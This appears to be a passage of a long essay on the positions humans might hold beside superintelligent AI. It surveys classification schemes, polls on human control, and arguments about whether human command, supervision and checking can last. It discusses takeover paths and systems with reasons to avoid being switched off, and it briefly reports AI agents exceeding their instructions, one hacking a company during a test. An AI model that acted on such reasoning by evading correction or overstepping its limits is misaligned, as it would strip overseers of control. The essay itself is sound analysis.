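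Fast adoption within a laboratory still does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Narayanan argued in September 2026 that AI now wrote nearly all the code at software companies, but that these companies still needed engineers and released products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, and so to remain a bottleneck. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam calculated in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, using a different measure, roughly estimate that the loop is much closer to that threshold. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but does not expect a fast takeoff.

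Kapoor and his colleagues tested the disputed step directly by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits the gap between AI's performance on problems a computer can check and its performance on everything else. But the test covered particular agents at a time of rapid improvement, and the researchers plan to repeat it with newer models. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

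Slow change would not prove them right either. In *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from May 2026, a writer on LessWrong objects that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The objection is fair, since electricity also spread slowly, but nobody had to ask whether it would eventually do its regulators' jobs.

### The singularity as a frame

The idea of a singularity has faults, but it draws attention to a possibility that studies of adoption could miss. If a single company's models began to improve themselves quickly, surveys of working hours would show very little, because the change would start with a few thousand researchers. The idea also raises the questions of how long institutions would have to respond and whether an AI would remain a tool. Narayanan himself thinks that fully autonomous self-improvement could cause people to lose their collective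 control over AI, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, also see a limit to prediction. They decline to describe what might follow the world of advanced AI they foresee, and compare the attempt to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They place this limit further in the future than Vinge did and concentrate on the period before it, whereas he made the limit itself his subject.

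Discussions of the singularity mostly leave this out. The care home's bed sensors and Singapore's road charges changed what some people could find out about others, or make them pay, without any machine becoming very intelligent. A forecast of when AI will surpass humans doesn't cover who will own it, who will have to use it at work, or who will be able to refuse. It can also narrow the remedies people consider. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief that capability decides everything, and so concentrate on slowing AI development. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee argues that fear of a runaway loop leads people to condemn any use of AI to improve AI, which is an old practice in the field. The employee still supports laws to stop companies from handing development of new models to AI without practical human oversight.

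Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Salvaggio asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. A model that helps write its successor's code is one part of a process that also needs researchers, data centres and investors. If the phrase makes that process sound as though it runs by itself, it hides Anthropic's managers, much as Weiser's rooms hide whoever runs the sensors. In October 2026 those managers still decided how much computing power the research would get and how much of METR's evidence the public could read.

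## How the possible positions of humans have been classified

Forecasts of when machines will surpass people do not settle how the two would then live together. Writers who have listed the possibilities classify them by quite different criteria, so the same name can refer to opposite arrangements.

### Kelly's five models

Kevin Kelly, the writer who had challenged Kurzweil's idea of the singularity, sorts by the kind of AI. In The Technium's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves*, an essay on Kelly's own site, he expects people to deal with thousands of kinds, under five models:

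- **Pets** are narrow systems with little autonomy, very good at one job, such as translation, and hopeless at the next.
- **Aliens** may be self-aware and think in unfamiliar ways, which makes them useful collaborators but hard to understand.
- **Spirits** are mild intelligences spread through a building, a power grid or even a piano. They protect the system they are part of, and cooperate with people as far as people cooperate with them.
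- **Slaves** do the unpleasant work, and their owners treat them as disposable.
- **Overlords** exceed people in intelligence and take over.

The first four names describe the machine's role, so readers must infer the human's, such as the pet's owner or the slave's master. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, the reverse of Kelly's model, in which the machine is the pet.

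Only the overlord model puts people below the machine, and Kelly thinks it highly unlikely. He argues that every real mind involves trade-offs, so none can be the best at everything. But a machine could rule people without being the best at everything if it were better than they are at the few things that bring power, such as making money, persuading people and breaking into computers.

Kelly's spirits resemble Vinge's Digital Gaia, except that they are slow and not very bright. They still put people in an awkward position, because dismissing the spirit of the power grid, unlike dismissing a servant, would mean giving up electricity.

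Kelly didn't expect people to treat AIs as friends, parents, lovers or co-workers. He seems roughly right about the first three so far. Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study* reports that only 5 per cent of American adults in a Quinnipiac University poll had used AI for companionship. He may be wrong about co-workers, since companies already divide software projects between engineers and AI agents.

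### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The physicist Max Tegmark sorts by how history turns out. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve outcomes, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises briefly. A summary of the book by Innovation Vista puts them in three groups:

- **People live with superintelligence.** Property rights keep the peace (libertarian utopia), an AI governs by strict rules that most people approve of (benevolent dictator), a hidden AI steers events while people feel in control (protector god), people confine an AI and use its inventions (enslaved god), or an AI keeps some people like zoo animals (zookeeper).
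- **Something prevents superintelligence.** One superintelligence blocks any other and otherwise interferes as little as it can (gatekeeper), a human surveillance state bans the research (1984), people go back to living without modern technology (reversion), or shared property and a guaranteed income remove the incentive to build one (egalitarian utopia).
- **People die out.** AIs get rid of them (conquerors), AIs replace them so gracefully that people regard them as worthy children (descendants), or people destroy themselves first (self-destruction).

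These groups show whether people survive and whether a superintelligence exists, but not how much power people have. For example, the zoo is in the same group as the libertarian utopia. The gatekeeper counts as prevention, although a superintelligence has a permanent veto over human technology. The benevolent dictator and the protector god have much the same power and differ mainly in that people know about the dictator.

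### Games with children, novices and animals

Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, asked what games superintelligences might play with people. They reasoned from three unequal pairs, and found four kinds of game in each:

| | Adult and child | Expert and novice | Human and animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Hide and seek | Golf with a handicap | Throwing a ball for a dog |
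| Learning | Noughts and crosses | Coaching | Teaching a dog tricks |
| Observation | Watching a playground | Watching professional sport | Birdwatching |
| Domination | Tickling that goes too far | Killing weaker players online | Bullfighting |

Every pair has both friendly games and domination games, so the size of the gap in ability doesn't determine how the stronger party behaves. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that giving machines ordinary human ethics would not be enough, because people who have those ethics also hunt for sport. They also see a danger in well-meant games. Even if a superintelligence designed games that made people healthier and happier, the players might no longer be able to tell their own values from the ones it wanted them to have.

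All three comparisons fail in some respect. Children grow up, and good parents prepare them for it, but people who had not enhanced themselves would never catch up with a superintelligence. Parents also answer to other adults, and a court can remove a child from a cruel home, but a superintelligence might have no equal to answer to.

Novices can learn, change teachers or give up the game. An expert at one thing is also a novice at others, so a golf champion may need a dentist who plays golf badly. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be better than people in virtually every field, including dentistry.

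In these respects people would be worse off than children or novices. The comparison with animals is too gloomy in one way, because people build the machines. Wolves had no influence over the motives of the people who first tamed them, but people can choose what they train a machine to do, argue with it and pass laws about it. Most of this advantage comes before the machine surpasses them, and it depends on the training having worked.

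### Aristotle's regimes

A more recent scheme, from Inoue's workshop paper *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (January 2026), starts from political institutions. It borrows Aristotle's two questions about a regime: how many rule, and for whose benefit.

| Who has the superintelligence | Rule for the common good | Rule for the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI, or the organisation that controls it | Philosopher king | Tyranny |
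| A few competing states or companies | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| A network of AIs, people and firms that need one another | Polity | Mob rule |

Inoue thinks the network is the most promising, because members that depend on one another have a reason to keep it stable. But this dependence protects only the members that others need, and the AIs might come to need one another without needing people.

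The scheme also treats a superintelligence that rules in its own right the same as a company that rules by means of one. The public might not notice much difference, but the company's directors would hold power only in the second case. A philosopher king also has as much power as a tyrant, so his subjects could do nothing if he changed his mind.

### Four questions for every position

The positions are easier to compare if we ask four questions about each: who can command, who depends on whom, whether the weaker party can refuse or leave, and whether the arrangement rests on law, design or goodwill.

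An arrangement rests on law if a third party can enforce it against the stronger party. It rests on design if the stronger party couldn't break it even if it wanted to, and on goodwill if it could but doesn't want to. By these definitions, people living under a superintelligence trained to be kind are relying on goodwill, because nobody could make the machine behave differently if the training had gone slightly wrong.

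| Arrangement | Who can command | Who depends on whom | Can people refuse or leave? | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine as pet or slave | Its owner | Machine on owner, and owner on its work | Yes | Design, property law |
| Alien | People, though they may not understand it | People on its unusual thinking | Yes | Design |
| Spirit | The system, within its own domain | Each on the other | Only by giving up what it runs | Design |
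| Overlord or zookeeper | The machine | People on the machine | No | Goodwill, if anything |
| Libertarian utopia | Owners, over their own property | Varies with wealth | Yes, if they own enough | Law |
| Benevolent dictator | The machine | People on the machine | No | Goodwill |
| Protector god | The machine, secretly | People on the machine, unknowingly | No, since they don't know it rules | Goodwill |
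| Enslaved god | Whoever confines it | Its controllers on its inventions | The controllers can, others perhaps not | Design |
| Gatekeeper | People, except over superintelligence | Neither, for most purposes | Not on that one matter | Goodwill |
| Child | The parent | Child on parent | Not until grown up | Goodwill, backed by law |
| Novice | The expert, during lessons | Novice on expert | Yes | Goodwill |
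| Animal | The keeper | Animal on keeper, and farmer on herd | Rarely | Goodwill, some law |

Tegmark's egalitarian utopia, 1984 and reversion scenarios contain no superintelligence, so the questions apply to relations between people. The answers are still grim in the 1984 scenario. The questions don't apply to his three extinction outcomes, because no people remain. Inoue's philosopher king and tyrant have the same answers to the first three questions and differ only in goodwill.

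The answers also affect one another. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, and data centres could supply the revenue, governments would have less reason to bargain with their citizens. A constitution might then protect people less, even if its text stayed the same.

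### One household, several positions

Suppose a superhuman system runs the house of a retired couple, Ann and David. It locks the doors, sets the heating, pays the bills and dispenses Ann's heart tablets, and it makes fewer mistakes than they would. One icy night Ann wants to walk to a neighbour's house, and the system predicts that she will probably fall.

- **As an owner,** Ann can overrule the system. It warns her and opens the door. If she and David get tired of it they can buy another, and the pharmacist in town will still fill her prescription.
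- **As a customer,** she has to accept the terms of the company that runs the system, which keeps doors locked in dangerous weather. She can complain to a regulator, or change supplier when the contract ends.
- **As a ward,** she has the system as her guardian, because a court appointed it after she developed dementia. She can't overrule it, but a judge can.
- **As a pet,** she has nobody to appeal to, and every other house runs on the same system. It often lets her out, because it likes her to be happy. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should not want this position, however kind the machine.)

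The system is equally capable in all four cases, and an observer could tell them apart only when the system and Ann disagree.

Ann can also hold several positions at once. A mechanical key would give her command of the door but not of the tablets. If only David has the password, Ann is under his command, and he could order the system to keep her in. A November 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future raises the possibility of training AI systems to refuse illegal or unethical instructions. This would protect Ann from David, but the system would then decide which of its owner's orders to obey.

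Ann's position can change without anyone deciding that it should. After ten years, the pharmacy in town may have closed for lack of customers, and they may both have forgotten how her doctor worked out the dose. They still own the system and can switch it off, but Ann might not survive long if they did. Anyone who argues that human command can last needs to account for this dependence.

### What people expect, and what they want

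Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* reports a survey of 32 AI researchers with doctorates. Of those who answered, 63 per cent thought people would still have a role after the singularity, 33 per cent thought it could go either way, and one was sure that people would become irrelevant. About 22 per cent expected people to manage the machines, and 30 per cent expected them to find a niche among other intelligences. The percentages fit 27 answers better than 32, in which case the 22 per cent would be six people. The survey is also old, since the earliest period it considers for the singularity begins in 2021.

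Elon University later canvassed a larger group of technology experts and found that 44 per cent "hope or expect" that by 2035 designers will let humans easily control most decisions made with the help of technology. The figure does not separate those who hope for this control from those who expect it.

The public seems more pessimistic. YouGov interviewed 1,770 American adults in October 2025, and 63 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so advanced that "humans won't be able to control it anymore". Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*, which reproduces the poll's wording, also reports that 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 per cent must therefore have called both likely. These views are hard to reconcile, so many respondents probably didn't have a settled picture of the future.

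Polls about what people want are more consistent. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. Even in these futures, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused an earlier Blue Rose survey of giving prominence to alarming results and testing a political advertisement with a baseless figure about job losses. However, the AP-NORC poll also found a preference for human control.

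People's answers also depend on the decision. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey that offered four levels of human control:

| Who should decide | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 8% | 7% |
| AI, with human oversight | 30% | 26% |
| A human, with AI assistance | 42% | 41% |
| A human only | 18% | 26% |

In both waves about two thirds or more chose one of the shared arrangements. By the second wave, about 40 per cent wanted only humans involved in high-impact decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner or stop a therapy.

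Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a different view of some of these cases. According to Mills, he said in February 2026 that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he expects them to stay in charge of many other decisions. When Quinnipiac asked about an AI that read medical scans more accurately than humans, 81 per cent of respondents wanted a human opinion as well, and 3 per cent would have relied on the AI alone.

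Most questions in these polls are about who should command, and few are about whether people could refuse. In a Quinnipiac question that comes closer to the issue of refusal, 80 per cent of 1,397 American adults would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15 per cent would be willing. Thubron suggests in *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing* that those who were willing may think such a job is better than none. If so, more people would accept an AI supervisor as other jobs became scarce, even if they disliked the idea just as much.

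## Humans in command: owners, supervisors and checkers

Most poll respondents want people to go on giving the orders, even to systems far more capable than people are. People would set the aims, and the systems would work out how to achieve them. People are in command only if they still get their way when they and the systems disagree. A machine that did whatever people asked because it happened to share their wishes would serve them without being under their command.

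### Servants in appearance and servants as property

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil answered people who hoped to stay unenhanced and still keep their place at "the top of the intellectual food chain". He thought they would lose that place, but that the machines would seem to them like "transcendent servants" and would need only a trivial part of their powers to satisfy unenhanced people. He expected machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. If that means 10^24 times all human thinking combined, the machines could give every person a billion times as much thought as that person produces alone, using one part in a million billion of their capacity.

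Service that demands so little of the machines is more likely to last, because they would gain almost nothing by stopping. But it gives people no power over the machines, and Kurzweil doesn't claim that they would have any. Earlier in the essay he predicts that progress will get out of human control, and that people will lose the illusion of having their hand "on the plug". His machines serve because they revere their biological origins, and if that reverence faded, people could not restore it by giving orders.

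Vinge imagined that people could have their "most extravagant hopes". The main hope was that humans would become their own successors. People who remained unaltered would appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. The successors would presumably have to maintain that appearance, and they would decide which orders the slaves obeyed. An unaltered person would learn this by giving an order that the successors disliked.

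In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argued that companies should build and sell robots as slaves, by which she meant "servants you own", and that the law should treat them that way. In her view, servants are useful as long as nobody is dehumanised, and a robot can be a servant without being a person. She concluded that people may own robots, but that it would be wrong to let them believe their robots are persons.

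Bryson had modest machines in mind, such as physical support for the infirm, tutors for children and assistants for people with poor memories. About 30 per cent of households in a set of British villages surveyed between 1574 and 1821 had servants, and she thought robots could free people's time in a similar way without exploiting anyone. She said builders should back up a robot's memory continuously, make its body easy to replace, avoid a human shape where possible, and give owners access to its program so that they can see how it works. Nobody should then hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

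Ownership also settles who is to blame. Bryson treats a robot like any other tool, so the operator or the manufacturer is at fault for any damage. To show what happens otherwise, she describes an unstaffed railway station. It works well until a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. By removing the staff, the company has also reduced what passengers can expect of it.

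### The argument that command can last

Bryson's robots are less capable than their owners in most respects. To extend her argument to machines that are far more capable, one needs roughly the following premises:

1. People build the systems and choose their aims.
2. A system's aims do not change merely because it becomes more capable.
3. The builders succeed in giving it the aims they intended, or notice when they have failed.
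4. Those aims survive when the system learns new things or designs its successors.
5. The system lets people correct it or switch it off.
6. No competitor gains so much by dropping these safeguards that somebody does.

If all six hold, people can stay in command however capable the machines become. Vinge thought people could not. He complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequence, which is that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

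The comparison works against the second premise only if humans don't serve rabbits because humans are more intelligent. But rabbits did not design humans. Natural selection gave people appetites that have nothing to do with the welfare of rabbits, and cleverer people have the same appetites as everyone else. A system's goals depend on how it is built, and a chess program that beats every human still only plays chess. Vinge partly accepted this. He wrote that people are "the initiators" and can set the initial conditions, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

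This reply shows that lasting command is possible, but people would still have to build the right machine. Bryson holds that people determine a robot's goals, if only indirectly, by deciding how it acquires its intelligence. This is true in the sense that their decisions cause the robot to have the goals it does. But when developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of text and then reward some kinds of behaviour, the resulting dispositions are not necessarily the ones they chose.

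The third premise is therefore currently the weakest. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November to the prime minister from the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that AI agents exceeded their instructions many times during 2026, and that one hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

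Good's proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile doesn't cover the machines it would go on to design. If each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the original aims, and nobody corrects the failures, the chance that the aims are still intact after 40 redesigns (ten years at four a year) is about 67 per cent. But a system that pursues its aims has a reason to pass them on, and each generation should be better at it. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with every redesign, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The fourth premise could then be quite safe, but a system that is very good at preserving its aims will preserve them even if they are wrong.

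The fifth premise guards against this, but it also needs deliberate design. Almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can do very little to achieve that aim afterwards. Builders would have to make accepting correction one of the system's aims, which raises the same difficulty as the third premise.

Vinge also argued that competition would weaken human control. He expected any rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind to make it less able than a version without them, so people would choose the more dangerous version. If an agent completes a task in 100 one-minute steps and a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, the task takes over 18 hours instead of less than two. Until something goes wrong, a company that skips the approvals will beat one that keeps them.

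Some rules, however, make a system more valuable. Nobody will pay for a brilliant programming agent that ignores instructions. Competition therefore favours obedience where customers would notice disobedience, but it also discourages supervision that seems only to slow the work. If Vinge is right here, companies will sell systems that follow instructions very well and that nobody watches closely.

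### Whether anyone should want to be a master

Even if people could stay in command, it might be wrong for them to do so. One argument is that some of the unpleasant work people would like robots to do needs human-level intelligence, and a machine with that intelligence may be our moral equal. It is wrong to own our moral equals or to design them to do our labour, so people should not build robots to take over every undesirable job. The argument also covers a machine that enjoys its work, because making it for that purpose is part of the wrong.

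The step from intelligence to moral equality is doubtful. Bryson denies that perceiving, remembering and talking are enough to create an obligation. She argues that a robot cannot be frustrated unless somebody gives it goals it can't meet, and cannot mind frustration unless somebody programs it to find it distressing. Her later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, treats the moral status of AI as something societies decide through what they build and the ethical rules they adopt. It concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

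This makes human command depend on whether the builders did their duty. In 2010 Bryson could assume that a robot would have no distress unless a programmer put it in. Developers who train a model on human writing do not specify its reactions one by one, so they can't be sure they have left distress out, and there is no agreed test for it. If a company did build a system that could suffer, the company would have done wrong by Bryson's principle, but the principle would be much less help to the owner in deciding whether to switch the system off.

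Other objections concern what mastery does to people. Weiser warned designers about the appeal of an all-powerful slave, and Bryson asked whether those who want robot companions really want "a fairy god-parent smarter than themselves" whom they can boss about and pen up like a dog. She considered this narcissism mostly harmless. But the description also fits a person in command of a superintelligence uncomfortably well, and that person might soon do harm with so much power over neighbours who had none. Political philosophers call this problem domination.

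### Owning, instructing, supervising and checking

"Command" covers several different powers, which often belong to different people.

| Kind of command | What the person can do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Sell, replace or switch off the system | Property rights that somebody can enforce |
| Instructing | Tell it what to do | Knowing what one wants, and a system that complies |
| Supervising | Watch it at work and stop it | Time, and enough understanding to recognise trouble |
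| Checking | Judge the finished result | A test that the person can carry out or trust |

When an accountant asks an AI agent to prepare a tax return, an AI company owns the model, the accountant instructs it, and perhaps nobody supervises it. The tax office may check the result a year later.

A more capable system affects these powers differently. Owners don't need to understand the system, just as shareholders in a drug company don't need to understand its drugs. Giving instructions may become easier as systems get better at working out what people mean. Supervision suffers most, because the system does more, works faster and acts for reasons that are harder to follow. According to the UK institute's letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

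How hard it is to check a machine's answer depends on the task. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. A person can check an answer like this however intelligent the machine is. The same machine's thirty-year plan for a pension fund is much harder to check, because the fund would have to wait thirty years to see whether it worked.

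### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It also asks how to keep peer review working. An AI company has an interest in presenting ideas as plentiful and checking as the problem, but the problem is plausible.

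A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten has no backlog. If AI helps it think of 30 and test 12, the scientists test more than before, but after a year they have 216 untested hypotheses. They still choose the questions and own the equipment. They now also have to decide which hypotheses never to test, and they may well ask an AI to help with that too.

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists have an advantage here, because a computer can check a fully formal proof line by line. People then only need to make sure that the theorem states what they wanted to know. But a proof may be correct even if nobody understands it, including the person who submits it for publication.

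Suppose a conference required authors to explain their papers on video. It would be asking for a person who can answer for each paper, which is different from checking that the proofs are correct. A proof checker can verify a theorem even if its author can't explain a single step, while an author can clearly and confidently explain a proof that contains an error. The video would be a weak test, since an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. If reviewers also rely on AI, machines could both write and review a paper, with people doing little more than putting their names to it.

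### Doctors who would be checking a better diagnostician

The usual promise that a doctor will check a medical AI's work is less reassuring if the AI is the better diagnostician. Suppose that in 100 hard cases the AI would find the right diagnosis 80 times, and a physician working alone 40 times.

If a system diagnosed 80 of 100 cases correctly, a physician who got only 40 right alone would halve the number of correct answers by always preferring their own diagnosis. Always accepting the system's answer would keep all 80, but the check would add nothing. The check improves the results only if the physician corrects more errors than they introduce. A physician who corrected half of the system's 20 errors but wrongly overruled an eighth of its 80 correct answers would gain ten cases and lose ten.

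A physician who diagnoses poorly alone might still be good at checking an AI's diagnosis. Recognising a good diagnosis may be much easier than thinking of it, especially if the system names a rare disease that a blood test can check for. A large majority of Americans told pollsters that they would want a human opinion even alongside a more accurate AI. That opinion could make the diagnosis worse unless doctors learn when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

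A medical decision depends on the patient's aims as well as the diagnosis. An 85-year-old patient may not want the operation that would add most to her life expectancy, however accurate her doctor is. She can set the aim of her treatment without being able to check the diagnosis, as she did when her doctor was human.

### A ban on cars without drivers

Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis that crash less often than human drivers. One taxi tries to drive round police cars blocking a motorway, and the government responds by barring the whole fleet from motorways.

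The four kinds of command are separated in every ride these taxis give. The company owns the car. The passenger instructs it, but only about where to go. Nobody inside supervises the driving, and the government judges the results from outside. Police officers normally control traffic by blocking the road and expecting drivers to understand, but the taxi that tried to pass them had no driver they could order to stop or charge with an offence.

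The government has power over the whole fleet at once. If the fleet gives 100,000 rides a week, about ten a minute, officials cannot watch them all, but they can remove the cars from every motorway with a single decision. Officials do not have to drive better than the cars to do this, and they can ban the cars even though human drivers crash more.

A less capable party can therefore command a more capable one if it learns about failures and the law gives it the power to act on them. Here that power works through a company with permits, property and managers who answer to courts, and the cars have no interest in using motorways. Officials could not rely on the same arrangement with a superintelligence that had its own aims and no owner who could make it comply. A ban of this kind also comes only after something has gone wrong, which would be too late if the first failure was a catastrophe.

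### Who insists on human command

In the autumn of 2026, an AI company, a head of government and the Pope all called for people to stay in charge of AI, but they meant different things by it.

OpenAI is concerned mainly with instructions. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

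A model's good judgement can lead it to take over people's decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage of the Spec warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency "by substituting its own judgment". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may warn that they could regret it, but it should not act on its own prediction of their regret. Models must also support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step.

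Obeying someone is harder when their orders conflict. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should remind them of the earlier instruction and order the cake if they explicitly override it. The commentator thezvi would let users make such instructions harder to override. Someone has to decide in advance which of the user's instructions takes priority, and here OpenAI has done so.

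OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI writes the Spec, which is the only source of its models' highest-level instructions. Hundreds of millions of people can instruct the models, but OpenAI decides which of their instructions the models should follow. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

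The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to have a share of this power. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He was referring to AI that builds its successors without human direction, and he called for international agreement on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three would have developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check how they manage those risks, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors.

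These guardrails cover instructing, supervising and checking, and leave the companies as owners. They describe the desired outcomes, and the first requires something that Burnham's own AI Security Institute had just told him nobody knows how to guarantee. Britain hopes that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will sign a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027, which is a long time away at the pace METR measured at Anthropic.

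In a speech to AI scientists on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) ruled out delegating to machines any decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* translates his requirement as "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Informed oversight is the hardest of these to provide. A border official who approves every name on a computer's list of suspects has the authority to refuse, but exercises informed oversight only if they know why the names are there.

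Leo agrees with Bryson that machines are tools, and that treating them as legal persons would obscure human responsibility. He fears that anyone a machine harmed would have only a faceless entity to deal with, like the passenger at her empty station. He also says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose effects nobody can properly foresee or control. This answers Vinge's argument about competition only if buyers and governments come to share the Pope's priorities. He considers the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent problem, because many of the ethical principles are already known. People need to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and to obtain a remedy when it harms them.

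The United States has taken a different approach. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That would also put a human in command, but everyone else would depend on one person's judgement.

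## Humans as dependents: pets, wards and people without work

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, apparently warned in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

The remark about pets comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a block and push it off a platform. The article also quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that Life had misquoted this forecast, but it is less clear that he ever disowned the remark about pets.

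The article is not careful. It gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, calls some of the robot's publicity "scurrilous". The remark has also changed in the retelling. American Heritage (2001) dates it to 1967 and has Minsky predict that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

Minsky's reasons have held up better than his forecast. Darrach asked why people couldn't just unplug a machine that got out of hand. Minsky answered that switching off a system that ran a country's economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians were about three years behind and would then have the Americans at their mercy. In this argument, people leave the machine on because they have come to need it and because they have a rival, without the machine doing anything to defend itself.

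### Why a kind master is still a master

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked what would be wrong with being a machine's pet if the machine were reliably kind. His answer draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree when somebody dominates them, even if that somebody never interferes. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
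2. It can interfere arbitrarily, because nothing forces it to respect the other's interests as the other sees them.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

A slave with an easy-going master meets all three conditions. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea of liberty to AI, points out that a slave will usually do what the master would want because they expect trouble otherwise, so the master controls the slave without doing anything.

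Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. People worry about a superintelligence's motives because they assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If that is right, it could also interfere with almost anything they chose to do. A friendly one wouldn't want to harm them, but only its own wishes would hold it back. They would be free in the way that a dog with the run of the house is free. Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of building a superintelligence, people have strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

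Pettit does not think that government interference always makes citizens unfree. For him, their freedom depends on whether they can contest a decision and, if the government fails to persuade them, check its power, and kind treatment does not give people that ability.

Pettit also offers an everyday check, the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. A tenant who laughs at the landlord's jokes because the lease is up for renewal fails it, even if the landlord has no plan to evict anyone. Sparrow remarks that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that gazing into its cameras would not reassure us. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as pets do to their owners. The test is weaker evidence than the three conditions, though, because it mainly shows whether people feel dominated. A charming machine could put everyone at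 ease while holding all the power, and people wouldn't flatter a machine if they didn't know it ruled them.

### Ways out of the argument

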